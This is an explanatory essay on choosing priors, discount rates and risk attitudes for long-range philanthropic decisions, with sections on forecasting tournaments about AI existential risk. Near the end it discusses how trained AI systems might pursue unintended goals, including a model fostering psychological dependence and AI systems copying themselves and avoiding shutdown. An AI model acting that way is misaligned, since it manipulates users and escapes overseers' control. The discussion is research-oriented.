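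No one has found a definition of a natural machine. This makes it hard to rule out the dogmatic prior on the grounds that nobody would choose it, even though Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their examples are unnatural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and showed that the calculation has no stable answer. One could instead require that a machine translate easily to and from some reference machine, but someone would have to choose the reference. Part of this test is also easy to pass, since the machine behind a 1% dogmatic prior needs only seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

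Adding exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. But Leike and Hutter warn that an agent guaranteed to learn in every computable environment may have to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and may enter traps it can't leave. Exploration is safer where no mistake is permanent, but extinction is permanent, so an adviser can't explore to find out whether a project risks it.

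### Whether two priors can both be rational

If logic doesn't pick out a single prior, perhaps more than one is acceptable. Roger White argued against this in 2005, defending the uniqueness thesis. Suppose that, given the evidence about project B, it is rational to believe either that the project will succeed or that it will fail. Then a person could take a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random instead of studying the evidence. Either belief would be rational, so they would have no reason to think that studying the evidence was a better way to reach the truth. White thought this absurd and concluded that the evidence can't make both beliefs rational.

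Thomas Kelly, drawing on William James, replied that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that someone who cares more about avoiding errors may reasonably suspend judgement where a bolder person forms a belief. On his view, two rational people can therefore reach different conclusions partly because they weigh these goals differently. Miriam Schoenfield argued that people assess evidence by different standards, and that each person expects their own standards to lead to the truth more reliably than a rival's, so neither would want to take the pill.

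The Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts, illustrates this for probabilities. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The adviser who puts the probability of success at 10% expects an average penalty of 0.090 for forecasting 10% and 0.098 for forecasting 1%. The adviser who puts it at 1% expects 0.010 for forecasting 1% and 0.018 for forecasting 10%. Given their own probabilities, each has good reason not to switch. This defends both advisers against the charge that their probabilities are arbitrary, but it doesn't help a foundation decide which of them to hire.

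### When evidence brings different priors together

Permissivists can add that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Savage proved a theorem of this kind in 1954. Suppose two people consider the same finite list of hypotheses, both give the true one some probability, and both agree on how likely each observation would be under each hypothesis. If they see the same long series of independent observations, both will almost surely become nearly certain of the truth.

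Each good result from the 80/20 pilots described earlier multiplies project B's odds of success by four, and each bad one divides them by four. If eight pilots out of ten go well, the adviser who started at 10% ends at 99.8% and the one who started at 1% ends at 97.6%. With the weaker 60/40 pilots, reaching similar probabilities takes about 100 pilots.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962, which needs neither independent observations nor a finite list. It requires the second person to give a positive probability to every event that the first person does. The first person should then be certain that, as they both see more of the same evidence, the largest difference between their probabilities for future events will shrink to zero.

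These conditions are stricter than they sound, because someone who gives a hypothesis zero probability will never come to believe it. Suppose one person is sure that a coin is fair, and another has a uniform prior over every possible chance of heads, which gives zero probability to a chance of exactly one half. If the coin is in fact fair, they will come to agree about the next toss, but never about whether the share of heads will settle at exactly one half.

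Disagreement about what the evidence means is a bigger obstacle in practice. If one adviser suspects that organisers tend to choose unusually easy sites when they doubt the full project would work, a successful pilot could lower that adviser's estimate and raise another's. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem also puts no limit on how long opinions take to converge, and convergence, like market selection, requires more evidence than one century-long project supplies.

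### An event that has never happened

Suppose the foundation wants to know the chance of a kind of war that hasn't happened in 80 years of records. It assumes that the yearly chance is constant but unknown. Statisticians have two common default priors for such a chance. The uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and Harold Jeffreys's prior puts more weight near 0 and 1. Both are beta distributions, a family with two parameters, α and β. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, gives the formula for the probability that the event happens next time after it has happened y times in n trials:

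(α + y) / (α + β + n).

The uniform prior has α = β = 1, so it gives a 1/82 chance of war next year. Jeffreys's prior has α = β = 0.5 and gives 0.5/81. Under the uniform prior, the probability of n quiet years in a row is 1/(n + 1). After 80 quiet years, the chance of another 100 is therefore 81/181, or 45%, which leaves a 55% chance of at least one war. The table also includes an adviser whose prior has α = 1 and β = 999, which gives a starting estimate of 0.1% a year.

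| Prior | Next year, after 80 quiet years | Next 100 years, after 80 quiet years | Next 100 years, after 10,000 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.2% | 55% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 33% | 0.50% |
| Sceptical | 0.09% | 8.5% | 0.90% |

Suppose a shelter would provide 250 units of benefit if the war came within a century. Its expected benefit is 138 units under the uniform prior, 83 under Jeffreys's and 21 under the sceptical one. The shelter beats project A's 100 units only under the uniform prior.

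If the war had happened in 8 of the 80 years, the uniform and Jeffreys priors would give 11.0% and 10.5% for next year, so the choice between them would hardly matter. If the event has never happened, both estimates fall towards zero as the years pass, but the uniform prior's estimate stays about twice the Jeffreys prior's, even after 10,000 years. The convergence theorems concern the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio. When a decision has vast stakes, doubling even a tiny probability doubles the expected value.

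Appealing to indifference doesn't settle the matter either. An adviser who treats every value of the chance per century as equally likely, instead of every value of the chance per year, gets 36% for the next century rather than 55%. Jeffreys designed his rule to give the same answer whichever way the chance is expressed. But his prior depends on how the observer planned to collect the data, and it is hard to say what the plan was for a record that contains no wars.

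### Ranges instead of numbers

Someone looking at the table might conclude that the answer should be a range. Greaves considers this idea for cases with reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Charity evaluators recommend bednets because they save children from malaria. But saving children also changes the size of the population, which may have larger effects than the direct benefit, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Unlike the stories about the old lady and the dictator, these arguments don't come in matching pairs, so indifference doesn't help.

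Greaves suggests representing such a state of mind by a set of probability functions, and considers several rules for acting on it. A liberal rule permits an option unless another is better under every function in the set, so a foundation that puts project B's chance between 1% and 10% may choose either A or B. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no other is better under any function in the set, so it permits neither. She is tentative about all this, and allows that the right response may be to settle on a single number.

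If the two projects were exactly equal, improving B by 5 units would make it the better choice. With the range, the improved project is worth between 55 and 505 units, and the comparison with A is as unclear as before. Anthony DiGiovanni applies this to people who want to do the most good over the whole future. He argues that they are unaware of many possible consequences of their actions, so any precise expected value would be arbitrary. The defensible range is so wide, in his view, that they have no reason to prefer one action to another. One of his examples is an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Someone with no idea whether a pause would do good or harm shouldn't start to favour it because the number of signatures rises from 34,000 to 40,000.

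Vallinder raises a problem for ranges meant to contain every prior compatible with the evidence. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Anyone should now think it is close to fair. But the set of permitted priors includes a beta prior with α = 13,000 and β = 1,000, which amounts to having already seen 14,000 tosses with 93% heads. The 1,000 new tosses lower its estimate only to 13,500/15,000, or 90%. A mirror-image prior ends at 10%, and others end everywhere in between and beyond. So the range never narrows, however many tosses one sees, which philosophers call belief inertia.

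James Joyce, whose version of the view Vallinder criticises, accepts this result for the coin because he thinks someone who truly knows nothing also doesn't know how to learn from the tosses. That answer is tolerable for one strange coin, but Vallinder argues that the same reasoning applies to almost every belief, because before any evidence comes in, the permitted probabilities for nearly every proposition range from 0 to 1.

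Excluding stubborn priors solves the problem. If no prior may count for more than 100 imaginary tosses, the range after 1,000 real ones is 45% to 55%. But the evidence gives no reason to set the limit at 100. Vallinder concludes that defenders of ranges have to let the initial set of priors be largely subjective, which weakens their complaint that single numbers are arbitrary. Someone with a single fixed beta prior would at least learn eventually, though with the stubborn one above it would take a very long time.

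Since 2025, several replies to DiGiovanni's argument have defended acting on a best guess. One is that people are also unaware of many possible consequences of eating a sandwich, yet they eat it anyway. This is less persuasive than it looks. People have eaten billions of sandwiches without incident, which is evidence about the next one even if nobody can list every way it might go wrong, but there is no comparable record of attempts to improve the next thousand years.

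Another reply is that unknown considerations should cancel out in expectation. If someone hides two piles of objects, it seems reasonable to think each equally likely to be heavier, even though an exact balance would be surprising. Critics answer that this assumes what is in dispute. If conflicting reasons cancelled, learning that a breeze had blown a little dust from one pile to the other would be enough to decide which pile to bet on. People will accept that if they have a settled 50% credence, but not if they feel they have no idea.

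The two sides can still act alike. Under the liberal rule, a foundation with a range of probabilities may fund project B, and so may one whose best guess is 10%. They disagree about whether funding project A instead would be a mistake.

### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

Defenders of best guesses also cite people who forecast wars and elections. These forecasters can't list everything that might happen either, yet the best of them give precise probabilities that prove accurate. DiGiovanni doubts that this skill carries over to the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute has gathered some evidence on whether it does.

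The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants, 89 experts on subjects relevant to existential risk and 80 "superforecasters" with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. They made forecasts alone, then in teams, and could win money both for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers expected the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to produce agreement. The two groups' median answers were still far apart at the end.

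| Chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Some catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Humanity goes extinct from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| AI causes such a catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

A follow-up on AI in April and May 2023, reported in Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

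The final gap is about a factor of 200 in odds. Four good pilots in a row, each as informative as the 80/20 ones, would take a sceptic from 0.12% to 23%. Closing the gap therefore wouldn't take an enormous amount of evidence, but the participants couldn't find any evidence that would close it soon. The most useful question they found for 2030 was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

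The study traces the disagreement mainly to differences in worldview. Participants had plenty of contact with the opposing arguments, and their short-term forecasts explained little of the gap. The sceptics treated AI catastrophe as an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence, and they expected slower change and thought people would adapt. The concerned group thought the arrival of systems more capable than humans was dangerous by default, so the burden of proof lay on those who expected safety. This is close to a disagreement about priors, but the two groups also disagree about what the existing evidence means. The convergence theorems don't apply to people who interpret the evidence differently.

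Part of the disagreement was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The sceptics' median probability of very bad outcomes from AI over that period was about 30%, and the concerned group's was about 40%. For a foundation that doesn't discount later benefits, the two groups are much closer than their figures for 2100 suggest.

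The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most forecasters would respond to the same arguments. The experts may have chosen their subject because they were already worried. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two.

One could try to settle whose long-range estimates to trust by checking their short-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* does this for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress and were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across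 all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. Experts did do better on the AI questions, giving an average probability of 24.6% to the actual results on four benchmarks, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. But these questions tested forecasts of how quickly AI would improve, which is only part of what determines how dangerous it would be.

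AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reposted in 2026, argues that none of these probabilities comes from a validated model or method, and that governments shouldn't act on them. One of its two writers, Arvind Narayanan, advises the institute's long-running expert panel on AI, so the paper isn't objecting to forecasting in general. It is reasonable to demand, as the paper does, that officials be able to explain a probability to the public. But a government that sets the probability aside still has to decide how much to spend on the risk, and any amount makes sense only for some range of probabilities.

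By 2026 the institute was also studying AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports, after conversations with the institute's staff, that these systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, including those in ForecastBench, the institute's own test. The best systems are specialised, and general models are about six months behind. Philip Tetlock, who helped to found the institute, is part of a project that uses AI forecasters to estimate the chance of AI disasters of various sizes. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that these forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe that large from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. Smaller disasters happen often enough for forecasts of them to be checked, and Harford suggests that we might learn something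 from them about the larger ones.

That inference still needs a prior about how small disasters relate to large ones. The foundation also needs a conditional forecast, which compares what will happen if it funds project B with what will happen if it doesn't. When the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement, and thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters at conditional forecasting.

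## Whether choices reveal which setting is at work

Suppose a foundation picks project A over project B, and an adviser who sees only that choice wants to know whether to object. If the foundation thinks B has a 1% chance of success when the evidence supports 10%, the adviser can correct a mistake. If it accepts the 10% but is impatient or cautious, there may be nothing to correct. The mistaken estimate, the impatience and the caution would each lead the foundation to choose A, so the adviser can't tell from this one choice which of them explains it.

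Even when someone's choices change, it can be hard to tell whether their probabilities or their values changed. The forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who funded a malaria charity. They thought research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had a 0.001% chance of working, and they valued success at 10 billion lives. Its expected value was therefore 100,000 lives, less than the charity could save. Then both switched to alignment research, April because she had raised the chance to 10%, and Autumn because she had begun to count people in the distant future and now valued success at 100 trillion lives, with the chance unchanged. Both now put the research's expected value at 1 billion lives and fund it equally. Only Autumn has a new reason to guard against other distant threats,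 such as asteroids, so observing more of their choices might show who made which change.

For the foundation, the adviser can change one feature of project B at a time. The table shows what each foundation would then choose.

| Version of project B | Doubtful (1% chance) | Impatient (2% a year) | Cautious (square-root utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | A | A | A |
| A lottery with a known 10% chance decides whether it succeeds | B | A | A |
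| The benefit arrives in 10 years instead of 100 | A | B | A |
| 100 independent projects of 50 units each replace it | A | A | B |

Each foundation changes its choice in only one case, but the test assumes that each change to the case affects only one setting. A project that pays off in 10 years may also seem more likely to succeed, so a foundation that doubted its success might switch as well. The test also can't separate settings that respond to the same change.

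### Impatience or danger

Impatience and hazard both reduce the weight given to later benefits, and a constant discount rate adds them together. A fearful foundation with 0.1% impatience and a 2% hazard a year therefore discounts at 2.1%, as does an impatient one with 2% impatience and a 0.1% hazard. Both value project A at 81 and project B at 61, so both choose A, even though the fearful foundation gives civilisation a 14% chance of lasting the century and the impatient one gives it 90%.

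To tell the two foundations apart, the adviser needs to offer an option that changes the hazard itself, because they agree about every choice between earlier and later benefits. Suppose civilisation produces one unit of benefit a year for as long as it lasts. Both foundations value that future at 1/0.021, or about 48 units. If a project halved the yearly hazard for good, the fearful foundation would value the future at 91 units and the impatient one at 49. The fearful foundation would give up 43 units for the project, and the impatient one about 1. A foundation that turns the project down might still be fearful, though, if it doubts that the project would work.

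Economists have the same trouble when they estimate patience from behaviour. A bus company manager who replaces an engine early may be thinking about next year's breakdowns, or may just dislike running an old engine now. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) cites results by Rust (1994) and by Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showing that choices alone can't separate the discount factor from current payoffs. The economist has to add assumptions about the payoffs.

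A common remedy is to look for a change that affects later payoffs but not today's. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that such a change gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown, but the equation may have several solutions. In a simplified example, a change adds one unit of benefit next year and removes one the year after, and a person's choices show that it is worth 0.09 units to them today. If they weight next year by β and the year after by β², then β − β² = 0.09. Both 0.9 and 0.1 solve this equation, so the person may be fairly patient or care about little except the present.

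Another remedy is to ask people about the hazard. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) surveyed people about their chances of survival. In the working-paper version, a 28-year-old man puts his chance of living another five years at 92.8%, when it is actually 99.4%. His estimate implies a yearly hazard of 1.5% instead of 0.12%. An economist who assumed the man knew the true figure would mistake the extra 1.4 points for impatience.

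When Heimer and colleagues put the surveyed beliefs into a standard model of lifetime saving, the young saved 26% less than they would have with accurate beliefs, and the model fitted consumption data 88% better. Some of the apparent preference for spending early therefore seems to be a mistake about death rates, which a mortality table could correct.

### Curved utility or risk weighting

Suppose someone finds a sure 25 units exactly as good as an even chance of 0 or 100. They might have square-root utility, or they might value each unit equally and follow Buchak's rule with the risk function p². They might also have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), meaning they treat a gamble of fixed size the same at every level of wealth. The table gives the certainty equivalents of four gambles.

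| Gamble | Square-root utility | CARA utility | Risk function p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of 0 or 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Even chance of 0 or 200 | 50 | 28 | 50 |
| Even chance of 100 or 200 | 146 | 125 | 125 |
| A coin toss between a sure 25 and the top gamble | 25 | 25 | 18.75 |

Choices between gambles that pay one prize or nothing can't distinguish square-root utility from linear utility with the risk function p². Adding 100 to both outcomes distinguishes those two, but not constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) from p². The best test is a coin toss between a sure 25 and a 50% chance of 100, which Bottomley and Williamson use as an objection to Buchak's rule. An expected-utility maximiser who values the 50% chance at 25 also values the toss at 25, whatever their utility function. Someone who values the chance at 25 but the toss at 18.75, as p² implies, is not maximising expected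 utility, provided they understood the gamble and their answers are steady enough to show the difference.

These choices don't show that the person believes the coin is fair. A pessimist who thinks luck is against them, and so squares the chance of getting at least any given amount, would match the last column in every row. Buchak would allow the cautious person's attitude, but the pessimist is wrong about coins. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to ask the person how likely the coin is to land heads.

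### Probability or value

Three homeowners would each pay up to £1,000 for complete protection against a flood this year. Ann thinks a flood is unlikely but would lose a lot in one. Ben thinks a flood is ten times as likely as Ann does and would lose a tenth as much. Carla thinks a flood is as likely as Ann does and would lose the same amount as Ben, but she has no savings, so each pound would matter to her eleven times as much after a flood as it does now.

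| | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flood | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Loss in a flood | £100,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Worth of a pound after a flood | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Most they would pay for protection | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Most they would pay for a ticket worth £100 if it floods | £1 | £10 | £10 |
| Most they would pay for protection after a flood warning | £16,800 | £6,900 | £6,900 |
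| Most they would pay for the ticket if the chance were 50% | £50 | £50 | £92 |

The ticket and the warning both distinguish Ann from Ben, but neither distinguishes Ben from Carla. The warning is 20 times as likely before a flood as at other times, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies both Ben's and Carla's odds of a flood by 20. It doesn't change the value Carla puts on a pound, so their choices continue to match as evidence comes in.

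Economists call Carla's utility state-dependent because how much she values a prize depends on which state of the world occurs. Savage's theorem assigns her a 10% probability of a flood because her choices match Ben's. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that this assignment relies on a tacit convention that prizes are worth the same in every state, which the axioms don't imply. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* adds that infinitely many priors fit the same preferences, so the claim that Savage's probabilities are a person's actual beliefs is untestable.

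The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made a similar point with currencies. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 150 yen next year, and a trader who counts his wealth in dollars thinks the two rates are equally likely. He doesn't care which rate he has to bet on to win $3. But 300 yen would be worth $3 at the first rate and $2 at the second, so if the prize is 300 yen, he would rather bet on the first. An observer who treats dollars as the fixed measure of value infers that he gives the first rate a 50% chance, and one who treats yen as fixed infers 60%.

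Choices sometimes reveal state dependence. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) discusses a Mr. Smith whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. He gives each outcome a 50% chance, but he would be more cautious about money if she died. His utility would then be the square root of the amount he wins, rather than the amount itself. He can choose between a bet that pays 100 units if she dies and one that pays 100 units if some other event occurs, which has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. The first bet is worth 5 to him and the second 10, so he seems to think her death is less likely than the other event. With a prize of 9 units, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he seems to think her death is more likely. An observer who sees this contradiction can tell that the bets are not a reliable guide to his beliefs, but Carla's choices contain no such contradiction.

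The last row of the homeowners' table does separate Carla from Ben. It shows what each would pay if the chance of a flood were 50%. Carla's answer of £92 shows that she values a pound eleven times as much after a flood, so her real price of £10 implies that she puts the chance of a flood at 1%. This is roughly the idea of a theorem by Karni and David Schmeidler, which Baccelli uses to argue that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond actual choices. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* finds that Karni and Schmeidler's system yields a unique probability, while a related one doesn't because it depends on an arbitrary choice of auxiliary probability. The method assumes that Carla can accurately imagine a situation she isn't in. A trusted forecast of 50% would make the choice real, but the observer would still have to know that she believed the forecast.

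People who violate expected utility can reveal more through their choices than people who follow it. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* shows that under some general models of how people respond to unknown probabilities, their choices determine both their beliefs and their utilities.

### Opposite forecasts behind one ranking

Savage's theory assumes that people can rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones. In Richard Jeffrey's alternative, they rank only propositions, such as "it will rain", by how welcome each would be as news. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which rankings fit this theory and found that different beliefs can produce the same ranking.

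Consider two people's views of the next century. A value of 0 means that the news is no better or worse than hearing nothing.

| Next century | Pessimist's probability | Pessimist's value | Optimist's probability | Optimist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation thrives | 30% | 2 | 54% | 1.11 |
| It gets by | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| It collapses | 40% | −1.5 | 16% | −3.75 |

The pessimist thinks collapse is the most likely outcome, while the optimist thinks it the least likely but would mind it more. They still rank all the news the same way, including combinations. "It thrives or gets by" is worth 1 to the pessimist and 0.71 to the optimist, and ranks second for both. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) gives the general method. For a chosen number c, multiplying each probability by 1 + c × value and dividing each value by the same factor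 leaves the ranking unchanged. The optimist's figures come from the pessimist's with c = 0.4. The factor must stay positive, so if values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, only c = 0 works and the ranking fixes the probabilities.

One gamble would distinguish the pessimist from the optimist. Suppose they could choose between getting by for certain and a coin toss that leads to either thriving or collapse. The pessimist would take the toss, which is worth 0.25 on that view, and the optimist would refuse it, because it is worth −1.32 on theirs. But nobody can make a coin toss decide the fate of civilisation. Broome explains that other theories determine probabilities more precisely because they include preferences over gambles like this one, which may be causally impossible.

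According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, James Joyce thinks Jeffrey's theory is right to leave a person's beliefs undetermined, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't fix them. He suggests adding conditions on which events the person finds likelier. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) note in *Notes to Decision Theory* that in Bolker's framework, two probability functions that rank all propositions in the same order must be identical. Asking a person enough questions about which of two propositions is likelier would therefore identify their probabilities, and here a single question about thriving and collapse would be enough.

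The pessimist and the optimist disagree about something that the next century will provide evidence on, so it seems too quick to draw the stronger conclusion, as some people do, that a probability is just another part of a preference. But an adviser can't show from their preferences alone that either of them has made a bad forecast.

### Asking, and looking inside

The adviser could ask the foundation what chance it gives project B, but that assumes the board answers honestly and acts on the belief it reports. Economists often prefer bets because they show which beliefs people are ready to act on. Paying for accurate forecasts gives people a reason to be honest, but brings back Carla's problem. Baccelli imagines a political expert who believes a candidate will win, but who would bet on his opponent because she thinks his victory would be so disastrous that money would no longer matter to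 her. A payment for accuracy would distort her forecast for the same reason, so an unpaid question might work better.

Asking for reasons can also help, because "we doubt it will work" and "a century is too long to wait" call for different replies from the adviser. But people may not know why they chose, or may give whichever reason sounds most respectable, so the adviser can check a reason against further choices. If the board says it only doubts project B, it should accept a lottery with a known 10% chance of the same benefit on the same date, and if it refuses, doubt isn't the whole explanation.

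A researcher can also examine the probability that a language model assigns to each possible next word. The researcher can ask whether project B will succeed and read the probability of "yes", whichever word the model prints. This method assumes that the probability measures the model's confidence that the project will succeed, but it may also reflect the wording of the question. Rephrasing the question, or swapping which answer counts as "yes", helps to check for this.

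It also assumes that the model uses the same estimate when it chooses. A model could give project B a 10% chance when asked and still choose as if the chance were 1%, and its written reasons may not describe the computation that produced the choice. Researchers can test whether the model uses its stated estimate by altering the internal state that seems to represent it and checking whether the choice changes. They can also give a model the same choice thousands of times from the same starting point, changing only the date, the odds or the number of projects. This would be harder with a foundation's board, which would remember its earlier answers.

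## What corrects a wrong setting when results come late or never

Suppose the adviser learns that the foundation rejected project B because it gave the project a 1% chance of success. To show that this was a mistake, the adviser needs evidence that 1% is too low. A weather forecaster with a bad method gets evidence of the problem the next day, but the foundation would have to wait a century. If the foundation rejected B out of impatience, it isn't clear that any result could show the decision was wrong.

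### Correcting beliefs and correcting goals

AI researchers have argued about a similar problem. Soares thinks that training makes systems competent but leaves their goals open. He compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into, and he sees no comparable well pulling them towards the goals their trainers had in mind. His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but when people became clever enough to understand this, they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms.

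*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, compares two training errors. In the first, flawed data teach a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2. When the model later helps to design a suspension bridge, its calculations are inconsistent, so it finds the error and stops relying on the habit. In the second, flawed data teach a model to be nice to people but also to make them psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice that it wants people to depend on it, but whether it tries to remove that desire depends on its other desires, and it could just as well decide that it dislikes being nice.

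Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that values should carry over to new situations more easily than skills do, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the component that scores a model's answers is often a small addition to the model. People also discuss their values constantly, so a model trained on human writing has plenty to learn from. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* similarly gives the example of someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague but is still firmly against making one.

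Millidge cautions that researchers still have to decide which values to give an AI, and that a system optimising hard against its scoring component may find flaws in it.

Millidge and Soares are partly addressing different questions. Millidge makes a good case that AI systems will know what people value, but Soares is worried about what they will pursue, and he says in advance that good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him. Millidge's case is also stronger for outcomes than for the three settings. Nearly everyone can see that 5,000 years of healthy life are better than 100, but it is much harder to judge how far a 90% chance of failure and a century's delay should count against the 5,000 years. The written record on that includes both Stern and Nordhaus, who disagree. Millidge suggests that a system unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad. That is itself a cautious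 risk attitude, and a foundation that adopted it would reject project B and most other long-range projects.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage of training on synthetic documents about a model's "model spec", the developer's description of how the model should behave. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had described. The same examples of good behaviour therefore fit more than one set of values, as Soares would expect, but the trainers could influence which set the model adopted.

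OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results. Training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI affected behaviour in tests similar to the training material, but the gap between the two kinds of training closed as the tests became less similar. In more realistic tests, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. Neither experiment involved a sudden leap in ability, which is when Soares expects alignment to fail.

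### Which settings get a signal

The foundation's settings have several parts, and results could correct some of them much sooner than others.

| Part of a setting | What could show that it is wrong | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that a large stake on a repeated bet makes wealth grow | Falling wealth | Within a few hundred bets |
| Caution about a single large gamble | No result | Never |
| Prior for events in the next year | Scores on many forecasts | Months or years |
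| Prior for a century-long project | The outcome of that project | A century |
| Growth forecast in the discount rate | Economic statistics | Decades |
| Hazard rate | Wars, pandemics and near misses | Irregularly |
| Pure time preference | No result | Never |

A gambler who wrongly thinks that very large stakes will make him rich soon loses money if he bets repeatedly. But results correct only beliefs about what a stake does, so they don't correct Tom or Harriet, who already know what to expect from their stakes.

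Ruin can also come too late to correct a strategy. If a strategy has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, about 74% of the foundations that follow it will not have been ruined after 30 years, and their directors may reasonably conclude that it is safe. The other 26% will know it is unsafe but will have no money left to follow a safer one.

Even a complete record of the next century wouldn't help correct a rate of pure time preference. Suppose project C will certainly produce 500 units in 100 years. A foundation that discounts at 2% out of impatience values C at 69 units and project A at 82, so it chooses A. If everything happens as forecast, the foundation will have made no false prediction to learn from. Later directors may wish that it had chosen C, but this would only show that they are less impatient about benefits that have now arrived.

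The hazard rate is a forecast, but nobody would survive to notice the most important error in it. A century without extinction is about 2.5 times as likely if the yearly hazard is 0.1% as if it is 1%, so surviving a century seems to favour the lower figure. Some philosophers doubt that survivors can reason this way, because they would have observed their own survival whichever figure was right.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* describes a way to make progress without waiting for results. Moral philosophy, macroeconomics and military strategy lack a perfect outside judge like the one chess has. Armies lose wars and firms go bankrupt, but such lessons are rare and damaging. People also rely on discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without seeing any new data.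 Their discernment also improves with practice.

Reflection can improve the foundation's settings in the same way. The directors might realise that they have counted the risk of war twice, or that they don't believe the forecast their discount rate implies. But people with consistent settings can still disagree, and then discernment is harder to trust. A philosopher's sense that the 23rd century deserves full weight can't be tested by proof, as a mathematician's hunch eventually can.

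### Attitudes that define a mistake

Anthony DiGiovanni, who argued for ranges of probabilities, calls an idea a "wisdom concept" if our views on it affect what we would count as a catastrophic mistake and nobody can clearly verify that one view is more correct than another. His examples include how to choose priors, when to use a range instead of a number, and whether to accept tiny chances of vast benefits. He would add a third condition, which he admits is controversial, that these views are not just preferences. If he is right, some settings need to be defended even though results can't test them.

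He illustrates the problem with a conversation between two copies of an AI that has mastered everything objective feedback can teach. They are considering whether to cooperate with distant superintelligences they can never contact. The answer depends on whether those superintelligences make decisions as they do, and one copy puts the chance of that at 0.213. The other asks why it trusts the method behind this number. The first replies that the method produced good forecasting scores in many other settings. Asked why that is a reason to trust it here, the first copy suggests leaving the question to copies of itself, but the humans have already done that. The two copies then turn to their developers' views, suitably idealised, but can't say what "idealised" means.

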